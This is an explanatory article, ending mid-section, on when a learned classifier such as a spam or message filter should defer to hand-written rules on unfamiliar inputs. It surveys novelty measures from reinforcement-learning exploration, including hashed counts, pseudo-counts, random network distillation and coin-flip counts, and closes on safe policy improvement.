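# When a Learned Classifier Should Defer to Simple Rules on Unfamiliar Inputs

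## Learned models, rule-based fallbacks and the decision to defer

A learned classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort inputs into categories. Many spam filters and malware scanners work this way, as do the guard models that screen requests to chatbots. Such a program tends to do well on inputs that resemble its training data. On other inputs it must still return one of its categories, and it may assign high confidence to a wrong one. Deferral is a possible remedy. The system estimates how familiar each input is, and when the familiarity is too low, a fallback makes the decision instead. The fallback is a simpler system, usually a set of hand-written rules.

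*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces classifiers that can abstain back to work from 1970, before deep learning. When such a classifier abstains, a human expert can take the case. Deferring to rules replaces the expert with a program, which can also be wrong.

### A message filter in two parts

A service might have a filter that must allow or block each message it receives. The filter contains a learned classifier, trained on a large archive of labelled messages, and a short list of written rules.

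The rules might simply be a blocklist. *FLAME* (2025) gives a formula for one used in a chatbot moderation engine. The engine reduces each word of a message to its dictionary form, splits the message into runs of one, two and three words, and outputs 1 (block) if any run is on the banned list and 0 (allow) otherwise. Anyone who has the list can predict the result for a given message, but a message with no banned phrase gets through whatever else it contains.

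Spam filtering shows what simple rules and learned classifiers each do well. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that a single rule, looking for the word "click", caught 79.7% of Graham's spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. Graham spent six months writing more rules, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. Graham then counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, and computed a spam probability for each new message from the fifteen words that best distinguished the two kinds. On Graham's own mail, this learned filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages. One of its best indicators was "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, which Graham had not thought to look for.

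Gmail went through a similar change on a much larger scale. According to Google's *How machine learning in G Suite makes people more productive*, its anti-spam team spent over a decade writing new rules for individual spam patterns, which reached 99 percent accuracy, and began adding machine learning in 2014. Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, describes newer models that work alongside the rules and the older models and block around 100 million additional spam messages a day, including messages made of images and mail from newly created domains.

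Written rules fail on cases their writers did not foresee. Blocklists are fast and simple, but *Aetheria* (2025) notes that they cannot tell a threat from talk about a video game, and that deliberate misspellings defeat them. The social network Bluesky's automated moderation applies written rules to the scores of a commercial image classifier. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 posts that this pipeline had probably missed, using the best available approximation of Bluesky's rules. In 22 of them, the classifier's score fell just short of the threshold in the rules. In others, the classifier detected the relevant kind of content, but no rule acted on it. These misses show how easily a rule list leaves gaps, but they do not test deferral, because Bluesky's rules act on a classifier's scores instead of replacing the classifier.

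### Why confidence does not measure familiarity

An obvious way to decide when to use the rules is to check the classifier's confidence. A neural classifier computes a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, the confidence depends only on the gap between the scores: a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 10 gives about 99.995%. The calculation does not use the number of similar messages in the training archive.

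*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem occurs in a common family of networks, those built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Almost any input, multiplied by larger and larger numbers, eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the highest score and the others grows with the multiplier. Under a mild condition on the network, the confidence therefore approaches 100% as the input moves away from everything in the training set. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem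 does not directly apply to images. For a text filter, it is a reason for caution about the method more than a prediction of how the filter will behave.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that has seen only cats and dogs. It has learned the features that separate the two, so if an airplane happens to have one of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog. They also tested a language model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They set the uncertainty threshold so that 95% of familiar examples passed as familiar, then fed the model text from two other datasets. More than 95% of one and 92% of the other also passed. A message filter seems open to the same failure. Suppose its archive holds advertising spam and ordinary mail, and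 a new kind of fraud arrives as a polite note from a colleague. The note has the features of ordinary mail, so the classifier confidently allows it.

Current content filters make confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often guard models misclassify a benchmark example with confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, made such errors at a substantially higher rate than the paper's proposed model. Unfamiliar inputs may not cause all of these errors, but a rule that defers only when confidence is low would catch none of them.

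Low confidence often comes from ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity. Kumaran points out that a newsletter can be spam to one person and important to another. The archive may hold thousands of nearly identical newsletters, half of them marked as spam, and a good classifier will then correctly put the probability of spam near 50%. Such an input is ambiguous because there is plenty of data but the labels are mixed. An input is unfamiliar when there is little data like it, such as a message in a language that the archive barely contains. Hendrickx and colleagues separate the two as "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection"; much of the machine-learning literature uses the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

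More training data makes unfamiliar inputs familiar, but ambiguous inputs stay ambiguous. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* with a dataset of handwritten digits to which they had added digits with several plausible readings. As they trained networks on larger portions of the dataset, a measure of how densely the training data surrounded an input rose, while the spread of the softmax probabilities stayed about the same. That spread separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it was useless on pictures of clothing, which were absent from the training data. Networks trained on the same data could give the same picture any value from low to high.

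A filter that deferred on low confidence would thus send its newsletters to the blocklist, which has no useful information about them, and would itself classify the polite fraud. The filter needs a separate measure of familiarity, and not every such measure is sound. Some methods use the classifier's internal features to compute how far an input lies from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and a distance measure of this kind scored 0.537 at telling the dogs apart from the training classes, where 0.5 is chance.

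### The deferral rule and its four outcomes

Write h(x) for the learned model's decision on input x, g(x) for the fallback's decision, n(x) for the familiarity of x, and τ for the threshold. The deferral rule is then:

decision(x) = h(x) if n(x) ≥ τ

decision(x) = g(x) if n(x) < τ

The familiarity n(x) can be the number of times x occurs in the training data (a visit count) or an estimate built from similar inputs. Raising τ lowers coverage, the share of inputs that the learned model decides. If a novelty score is used instead of n(x), the inequalities are reversed, because novelty rises as inputs become less familiar.

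Graham's spam filter already applied a small version of this rule to individual words. It calculated a spam probability only for words that had occurred about five times or more, and gave every other word a value of 0.4, which Graham had picked by trial and error. But the learned filter still decided on the message as a whole.

Hendrickx and colleagues give almost the same formula for what they call a separated rejector, with an abstention in place of g(x). They point out that a separate familiarity check can go in front of any existing model and makes it clear afterwards why the model did or did not decide. But because the check ignores the model's output, it cannot use information from the model's past mistakes.

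Whether deferral helps on a given input depends on both parts of the system:

| | Fallback right | Fallback wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | No change: the decision is correct either way | Harm: a correct decision becomes an error |
| **Model wrong** | Gain: an error becomes a correct decision | No change: the decision is wrong either way |

Deferral helps in only one of the four cells, where the model is wrong and the rules are right. The top row consists of false alarms, in which the system defers on inputs the model would have handled correctly. These do damage only in the right-hand cell, where the rules are wrong. In an allow-or-block filter, the classifier and the rules agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so deferral changes the decision only when exactly one of them is right.

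Suppose the filter defers to the rules on 1,000 unfamiliar messages. The classifier and the rules are both right on 600 of them, only the classifier is right on 100, only the rules are right on 200, and both are wrong on the last 100. Deferring corrects 200 errors and introduces 100, a net gain of 100 correct decisions, which is the difference between the rules' 800 correct answers and the classifier's 700. So even if the classifier does badly on unfamiliar messages, deferring helps only if the rules do better on those same messages.

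Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the corresponding result for single inputs. The best possible policy is to defer whenever

P(fallback right | x) − P(model right | x) > c

where c is the cost of calling the second system. They had in mind a small model that passes hard cases to a larger and more expensive one, but nothing in the formula requires the second system to be larger. Familiarity bears mainly on the second probability. Deferring by the first model's confidence alone, they found, is as good as the best rule if the second system is equally reliable on every input, and it can fail badly if the second system is a specialist that does well on only part of the data. The same argument should apply to familiarity.

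A short rule list is very specialised. It is reliable on the phrases it contains and applies a default to everything else. An unfamiliar message will often match no rule, so deferring to the rules often means applying the default. Under a blocklist like the one in *FLAME*, the default is to allow, so deferral lets in a new kind of fraud even if the classifier would have blocked it, perhaps by luck. With the opposite default, the filter would block every strange but harmless message that matched no rule. Which is worse depends on the service. Graham judged that for most email users, losing a legitimate message is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam, but for a payment system, letting fraud through might be worse than blocking a legitimate message. Deciding whether to defer therefore requires weighting the harm and gain cells, rather than just counting correct decisions.

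### States, actions and policies

Researchers have tested this kind of deferral mostly on systems that choose actions rather than label content. These systems come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. At each step the program observes a state, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and takes an action, such as going or waiting. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

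A policy that chooses among only a few actions closely resembles a classifier. As Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a neural policy of this kind commonly ends in the same softmax function, with one probability per action. Conversely, *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) turns any classification task into a decision process in which each training example is a state and each label is an action. A correct label earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and the next example is chosen at random. A policy that collects the most reward is therefore also the most accurate classifier. For the message filter, the message is the state, and "allow" and "block" are the actions.

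The deferral problem is much the same in imitation learning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers a program that learns by copying an expert. In states that never came up during training, the program has no information about what the expert would do, so its choice is essentially arbitrary. A softmax policy still outputs a probability for each action in those states.

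When results about actions are used as evidence about content filters, one difference that matters is what to count in the training data. A "spam" label on a training message shows that blocking it was right and allowing it was wrong. A driving log may contain thousands of visits to a junction where the car always waited, but these visits provide little evidence about what would have happened if it had gone. For policies, it is therefore often more useful to count how many times an action was taken in a given state than how many times the state occurred.

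The other difference is that actions affect later inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) cites a result that a policy trained as a classifier, with error probability ε on the states the expert encounters, can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. This is because one mistake may lead to states the expert never visited, where further mistakes are likely. With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. A timely handover to the fallback can stop such a chain of mistakes. A message filter has less to gain from this, because most messages arrive regardless of what it did with the last one, although spammers do adapt over time.

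### Deferral among runtime safety measures

Safety engineers treat the detection of unfamiliar inputs as one kind of runtime monitoring. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys the methods for vehicles, robots and similar machines. It starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a traffic-sign reader built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. A familiarity measure could flag both signs, but the appropriate response may differ.

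When a monitor raises an alert, the system can call a human operator, switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance, or prompt its developers to retrain the model. Deferring to rules is the second option. The survey also distinguishes detectors that are part of the learned model from "wrappers", which are separate algorithms placed around it. A visit count that the system keeps outside the classifier belongs with the wrappers. Another wrapper that the survey describes calculates which states a learned controller could soon reach and passes control to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous. It responds to predicted danger, so an unfamiliar but safe state would not trigger it.

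Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. An autonomous system can handle an unknown situation safely, but its safety is no longer guaranteed, because its safety case assumed the intended domain. In the message filter example, the first customer to write in Icelandic is almost certainly harmless, despite being unfamiliar. A scam is still harmful even if the archive contains ten thousand copies of it.

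## Counting what has been seen: novelty measures from game exploration

The deferral rule needs a familiarity value n(x) for every input. Most ways of computing this value come from research on video games, where researchers used it to encourage exploration rather than deferral by giving programs extra reward for reaching situations they had rarely met.

Much of this work focused on one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next, so a program that learns from rewards gets almost no feedback. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. To give the agent more feedback, researchers add an exploration bonus to the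 game's own reward at each step. The bonus is large in new states and shrinks as they become familiar. The methods below differ in how they measure novelty.

### Exact counts

If there are few enough states, the program can keep a table of visits. Write N(s) for the number of visits to state s. The usual bonus is

bonus(s) = β / √N(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus relative to the game's own points. After 4 visits the bonus is half its first value, and after 100 visits it is a tenth. The square root comes from statistics, because the error of an average over N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an algorithm from 2008 that uses such a bonus and has a proven limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible.

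That algorithm counts each action in each state separately. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) compared this with counting states alone in games and simulated control tasks, and found no significant gain from including the action. They suggest this was because their policies were random enough to try most actions in any new state. A fixed driving log has no such randomness, so the problem of the junction where the car always waited remains.

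A high count shows that there is plenty of data, but the data may be useless. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test of a count bonus in a grid where some cells behaved randomly. The bonus fell at the same rate for random cells as for predictable ones, and the agent kept spending much of its time in cells where there was nothing to learn. For a message filter, the newsletters with mixed labels would be like the random cells.

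Exact counts stop working when inputs never repeat. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows this on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks whose observations include a clock. The clock makes every observation in an episode unique, so every count is 1, and an exploration method that relied on exact counts failed completely. Similarly, if each message carries a date or an order number, a filter that uses exact counts would treat nearly every message as new and defer on nearly all of them.

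### Hashed counts

Tang and colleagues made states repeat by giving similar states the same code. Their main method, SimHash, works as follows:

1. Turn the state into a list of D numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel.
2. Before training starts, draw k random directions in D-dimensional space and keep them fixed.
3. For each direction, write +1 if the state points towards it and −1 if the state points away from it. The k signs are the code.
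4. Add one to the count for that code, and use β divided by the square root of the count as the bonus.

Using more signs lets the method distinguish states more finely. Two states whose vectors lie 9 degrees apart get the same sign on a random direction with probability 95%. They would get identical codes about 19% of the time with the 32 signs that Tang and colleagues used for control tasks, and about twice in a million with the 256 signs they used for raw Atari images.

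The exploration method *SUN* (2026) counts the stored samples within a fixed distance of each new one, instead of using codes. When the distance was too small, most samples had no neighbours, and when it was too large, every sample had a large part of the stored data as neighbours. In both cases, the counts were too similar to be useful. For most distances in between, the agent explored about as widely as it did with true counts.

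The list of numbers in step 1 matters at least as much. Tang and colleagues compared raw pixels with a hand-designed summary, which records the average colour of each large square of the screen, and with features from a neural network that learns to compress the images. Average scores in four of their six games were:

| Basis of the code | Frostbite | Montezuma's Revenge | Solaris | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
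| No bonus | 2,869 | 0 | 2,758 | 121 |
| Raw pixels | 4,683 | 0 | 2,897 | 263 |
| Hand-designed summary | 3,150 | 238 | 1,201 | 616 |
| Learned features | 5,214 | 75 | 4,467 | 445 |

The hand-designed summary did best in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where it captured the positions of objects better, but in Solaris it did worse than no bonus at all. The designer of a message filter must also choose which differences to ignore. Suppose the code ignores digits so that order numbers do not make every message unique. A genuine invoice and a copy with a fraudster's bank account number then share a code, so the filter treats the copy as being as familiar as the original.

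Hash tables can also overcount by accident. To save memory, Tang and colleagues kept six arrays of about a million slots each and took the smallest of the six counts. Different codes can share a slot, so the result may be too high but never too low. If the codes spread evenly, an unseen code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a count above zero after 100,000 different codes have been stored, but about a 6% chance after a million. In game exploration, this error slightly reduces the agent's bonus. In a filter, it would let the classifier decide on an input that should have been left to the simple rules, so the arrays need to be much larger than the training archive.

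### Pseudo-counts from a density model

A density model learns from past inputs how probable each possible input is. It can give a sensible probability to a new input if similar ones have occurred before. Bellemare and colleagues showed how to convert these probabilities into counts.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to input x, and let p′ be the probability after the model trains on x once more. If the model were a plain tally in which x made up N of n inputs, the two probabilities would be

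p = N / n and p′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues treat N and n as unknowns. The first equation gives n = N/p. Putting this into the second gives p′(N/p + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Take p = 0.01 and p′ = 0.0109. Then N = 0.01 × 0.9891 / 0.0009, which is about 11. The extra sighting raised the model's probability by as much as it would raise the observed frequency of x if x had occurred 11 times in about 1,100 inputs. If the extra sighting had doubled the probability to 0.02, the pseudo-count would be about 1, and if it had raised the probability only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count would be about 99. All three cases start from the same p, but their counts differ because the count also depends on how much the model still has to learn from x.

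The formula fails if the model does not learn properly. If p′ equals p, the pseudo-count is infinite, so a model that has stopped learning makes every input look perfectly familiar. If p′ is lower than p, the count is negative. Bellemare and colleagues therefore require a "learning-positive" model, one whose probability for x never falls after training on x. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which applied the method to a stronger image model, PixelCNN, adds that the model's rate of learning must decay over time.

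Bellemare and colleagues checked their counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked up the screen for another 250,000, and then repeated both. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in line with the real count and stayed below the pseudo-count for the far more common starting position. But the real counts were about 140,000 for the start and 1,285 for the top, and the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these. The ratio between the start and top pseudo-counts was also off. An explorer can correct for the scale by adjusting β. For deferral, a threshold of 30 pseudo-counts does not correspond to 30 sightings, and the number it corresponds to may vary with the kind of input.

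In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with the bonus regularly passed through 15 rooms after 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues replaced the density model with something much easier to train. Random network distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns any input into a list of arbitrary numbers. The predictor network trains to reproduce those numbers on the inputs that the agent meets. The novelty score is the predictor's squared error:

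novelty(x) = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor can learn it only from examples, so the predictor's error should be small near the training data and larger elsewhere.

Burda and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed and varying the share of the other digit. The more examples of that digit the mixture contained, the lower the predictor's error was on new images of it. This is close to what deferral needs, because the test images were all new and only their class was more or less familiar. The test also showed that, with ordinary training, the predictor did not learn to copy the target on every possible input. Burda and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection, since a good enough predictor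 could do it and the score would then be useless.

A prediction error can be high for reasons other than novelty. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next image can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which it can never learn to predict. RND avoids this because its target always gives the same output for the same input. It also avoids errors from a predictor that is too simple, since the target can have the same design as the predictor. But imperfect training can still leave a high error on an input that is not new.

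In the game, RND reached an average score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus, 3,700 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. These results show that the bonus led agents to new places. That requires the novelty score to be roughly right on average over many steps, whereas deferral relies on the novelty score of a single input.

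The score also has no natural unit. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, point out that the rate at which it falls with repeated visits is not well defined, because it depends on how the predictor trains. They propose a variant in which the target's output varies randomly around a fixed mean, with variance σ². After n visits, the score is at most the sum of two terms:

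σ²/n + (the gap between the current predictor and a fully trained one)

The first term works like a count. If σ² goes to zero, this term disappears and the method becomes ordinary RND. The remainder depends on how far the predictor still is from its best possible version.

A theoretical result agrees with this. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies RND in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, the expected error of a fully trained predictor matches, up to a constant factor, the variance of a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The RND score is therefore high where the data would still allow such networks to give different outputs. But the error is zero at every training point, whether the input occurred once or a thousand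 times, so in this limit RND measures how well the training data cover an area and does not count repetitions.

Real predictors have finite width and rarely train to completion, so their error still partly reflects how often an input has been seen. In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*, where the input was just the row and column of a cell, the error fell with each visit much as a count bonus would. In a small test with 10 training points, Zanger and colleagues found that the gap between RND errors and ensemble variance shrank sharply as networks became wider, but they leave the theory for finite networks open. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) warns that seemingly small choices in the random network and the training procedure can substantially change the quality of estimates built on such errors. Two teams that both use "RND" on the same archive may therefore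 get quite different scores for the same message.

### Coin-flip counts

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) gets real counts from an ordinary prediction task. Each time an input occurs, the method flips a fair coin and labels that occurrence +1 or −1. It then trains a network to predict the label from the input. Because the labels are random, the network cannot predict them individually, and it minimizes squared error by predicting the average of all the labels that the input received.

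The size of that average indicates the count. The sum of N independent signs has variance N, so their average has variance N/N² = 1/N. Since the average has an expected value of zero, its expected square is also 1/N. With N = 2, for example, the average is +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected square is 1/2.

A single coin gives a poor estimate, because two flips can cancel out and make a rare input look endlessly familiar. The method therefore flips d coins for each occurrence and averages the d squares, which divides the variance of the estimate by d:

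1/N(x) ≈ (1/d) × ‖f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the network's list of d predictions.

Lobel and colleagues compared the coin-flip bonus with true visit counts in a 42-by-42 grid that the agent observed only as images. After 100,000 steps, the bonus was close to the correct 1/√N. PixelCNN got the scale wrong and gave the same bonus to states with one visit as to states with 25. RND followed the right trend with much more scatter, and its score fell too quickly for states with many visits. This comparison is the most direct evidence that coin-flip counts could support a threshold set as a number of examples, although a grid of 1,764 squares is far simpler than a mail archive.

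The basic method fails on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where Lobel and colleagues note that its output tends to be close to zero. An output of zero means 1/N = 0, an infinite count, so the method treats the strangest inputs as the most familiar. They fix this by adding the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that its average square is 1. Where the trained part outputs zero, the random part then gives a count of about 1. Without this correction, a game agent misses some bonuses, but a filter would send its most unfamiliar messages to the classifier.

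Researchers have since applied the method to text. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses it to count pairs of prompts and responses. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it in a tree search, where a language model explores alternative steps towards solving a problem and favours branches with few visits. In one of their examples, a branch had 8 visits and two new branches had one visit each. One new branch reworded the old derivation, while the other took a different approach. By exact count, the two were equally new. Coin-flip counts on the language model's internal features gave the reworded branch about the same count as the old one, and the different approach a lower count.

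Switching to these counts during the search raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for one model and 2.71 for another. But the counts matched meaning only loosely. Similarity in count had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 with similarity in a separate measure of meaning. In another test, 16 training updates on one branch raised the counts of branches with the same reasoning by 5.5%, while the counts of branches with different reasoning fell by 3.2%. Spammers constantly reword their messages, so a filter would benefit from sharing counts between rewordings, but on this evidence it would share only a small part of what it should.

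### The elliptical bonus

Henaff and colleagues use a measure that needs no extra network once each input has a list of features φ(x). Their elliptical bonus is

b(x) = φ(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(x)

where C is the sum of φφᵀ over earlier inputs, plus a small constant λ on the diagonal so that the matrix has an inverse. C records how much data lies in each direction of feature space. The bonus is small if x points in a direction with plenty of data and large if it points in a direction with little.

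The link to counting is easiest to see with one-hot features, where each kind of input has its own position in the list, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the archive holds 100 advertisements and 4 invoices, and λ is 1. C then has 101 and 5 on its diagonal for these two kinds. A new advertisement scores 1/101 and a new invoice 1/5, both roughly 1/N. A kind of message absent from the archive scores 1/λ, or 1. If features can take any value, a message can lie between kinds. One with 0.6 in the first position and 0.8 in the second scores 0.36/101 + 0.64/5, or about 0.13, mostly because it resembles the rarer invoices.

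If all of a message's features are zero, its novelty score is 0 and it looks familiar, even if the archive holds nothing like it. This could happen if the features respond only to patterns in the archive, so a filter would need a separate check for messages with all-zero features.

In Henaff and colleagues' method, the matrix resets at the start of each episode, so the bonus measures novelty within that episode. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), the bonus approximates a count of visits to each position in simple navigation tasks. To decide when to defer, a designer would instead compute the matrix once, over the whole training set.

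The result again depends on the choice of features. Before introducing their bonus, Henaff and colleagues tried to make exact counts work in MiniHack by counting only part of each observation. Counting the agent's position solved a task with several rooms but failed on a task called Freeze, while counting the game's text messages did the reverse. For their own method, they learned features by training a network to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. These features tend to leave out anything the agent cannot influence, such as the clock.

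A message filter has no such sequence of actions. The obvious substitute is the classifier's internal features, but familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have overlapping features, as with the dogs in Li and colleagues' work. Features from a general language model might avoid some of this overlap, but using them risks treating harmless differences in style as novelty.

### When high novelty means "do not act"

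Deferral uses the same scores for the opposite purpose. There is a precedent in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Novelty is then a reason to avoid an action, an approach researchers call anti-exploration. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains an RND predictor on an expert's recorded behaviour and penalises a new policy wherever the predictor's error is high. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates counts for each state and action from a fixed dataset. Its estimates matched the true counts after 10,000 random steps, but only in grids of 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 squares.

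These methods shape a policy during training. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a use closer to deferral, in which systems use visit counts or RND to decide whether an agent needs guidance. It warns that measures based only on visited states may miss uncertainty when the agent is near its goal but has not yet reached it. Engineers have also used RND as an alarm on deployed models.

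The change of aim makes some errors much more serious. An exploring agent that gets too large a bonus for a familiar state goes there and trains on what it finds, which shrinks the bonus. A filter that gives a familiar message too high a novelty score raises a false alarm, and nothing in the filter corrects the score for the next such message. If the filter gives an unfamiliar message too low a score, the classifier decides without any warning. The infinite counts from stalled density models, uncorrected coin-flip networks and empty feature lists all lead to scores that are too low.

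### Frozen and live counts

Exploration methods update their counts after each visit because the agent can also learn from that visit. A deployed classifier usually does not learn from the inputs it receives. If its counts keep rising, a type of input can be counted as familiar even though the classifier has learned nothing more about it.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the filter adds one to the count for each message that arrives. A fraudster sends 51 copies of a new kind of note. The rules decide the first 50, but the count has then reached the threshold, so the classifier decides the 51st, even though nobody has labelled any of the copies and the classifier has not changed. The fraudster can do this without knowing how the filter works. An RND predictor that keeps training on live messages has the same weakness, because its error on the notes falls with each copy.

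Freezing the measure after training prevents this. Zhang and colleagues freeze their coin-flip network when the language model is in use, so later visits do not raise its counts. For RND, a designer also has to freeze the averages and spreads that rescale the inputs, because Burda and colleagues update these as the agent plays. Pseudo-counts need more care because their formula uses p′, the probability after one more sighting. To get p′, the filter has to train a copy of the density model on each live message, record the new probability and discard the copy.

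Frozen counts also have a drawback. If a company starts selling to Iceland, its filter will treat every Icelandic message as unfamiliar until the counts are updated. The safe way to update them is to collect some of the deferred messages, have people check their labels, retrain the classifier on them, and only then raise the counts.

The choice of what to count therefore matters. Suppose 10,000 Icelandic messages arrive in a year, staff label 20 of them, and the training program goes through those 20 five times, making 100 training updates. With a threshold of 50, the system would send Icelandic messages to the classifier if it counted inputs or updates, but not if it counted labelled examples. Only the number of labelled examples reflects how much checked evidence the classifier has.

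The methods differ in how well they keep these numbers separate. RND's error can fall with every pass over the same 20 messages. Lobel and colleagues note that a density model for pseudo-counts must update exactly once per visit, so five passes would distort its counts. Their own method stores each occurrence with its coin flips, and further passes over the stored pairs only bring the network closer to the same average. If a programmer drew new coins on every pass, the network would estimate the number of updates, and five passes over the 20 messages would count as 100 messages. Lobel and colleagues also tally how often the network has trained on each stored state, because the estimate for a newly added state is not yet reliable.

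## A visit-count threshold with a guarantee: safe policy improvement

A frozen count needs a threshold before it can serve as a deferral rule. Safe policy improvement, a branch of offline reinforcement learning, provides a theory of what such a threshold guarantees. In its setting, an organisation has a policy that works tolerably well and a log of past decisions and their results. It wants to train a better policy from the log alone, with some assurance that the new policy will not do much worse than the old one.

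Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simple way to get this assurance. In their method, SPIBB, the new policy copies the old one, called the baseline, wherever the log has too few examples of an action in a state. The baseline can be a system that experts designed by hand, such as a dialogue system, an example Laroche and colleagues mention. In their experiments, however, the baseline chose actions at random, with set probabilities in each state.

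### Learners that know what they know

Laroche and colleagues took the idea from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), which sets out a general framework for learning. At each step the learner receives an input, which an adversary may have chosen. It must either answer within ε of the truth or reply "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. To qualify, a learner must fail with probability at most δ and say "I don't know" no more than a fixed number of times.

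If there are finitely many inputs and no noise, a learner can qualify by memorising. It outputs "I don't know" the first time it receives each input and repeats the stored answer afterwards, which amounts to a visit-count threshold of 1. Other learners exploit structure. In one example, three numbers describe each stretch of a route, and the cost of the stretch is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. If stretch [1,1,1] costs 3 and stretch [1,0,0] costs 1, then [0,1,1] must cost 2, but the cost of [0,0,1] can't be determined. Neither of these last two stretches has been visited, so a count threshold would defer on both, even though the data determine the cost of [0,1,1].

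A learner that must never be wrong may have to refuse far more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose a learner has to find out which of n yes-or-no features must all be present for a positive label. According to Li, Littman and Walsh, a learner that may guess can do this with n + 1 mistakes, while one that must be sure may need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 20 features, the first makes 21 mistakes and the second may refuse roughly 1,000 times. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats the framework as an extreme case in which the penalty is infinite for a wrong answer and finite for a refusal. For most message filters both penalties are finite, so some guessing is reasonable.

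The framework also assumes that the true answer follows a pattern the learner can represent. Li, Littman and Walsh left the case where it doesn't as an open problem, and the designer of a neural classifier can rarely be certain that the assumption holds.

Earlier exploration algorithms separated known states from unknown ones in order to send an agent towards the unknown ones. SPIBB learns from a fixed log and can't collect more data about unknown states, so it follows the baseline there instead of letting the learned policy act on guesses.

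### Copying the baseline on rare actions

Write N(s, a) for the number of times the log contains action a in state s, and N_min for the threshold. In each state, SPIBB does the following:

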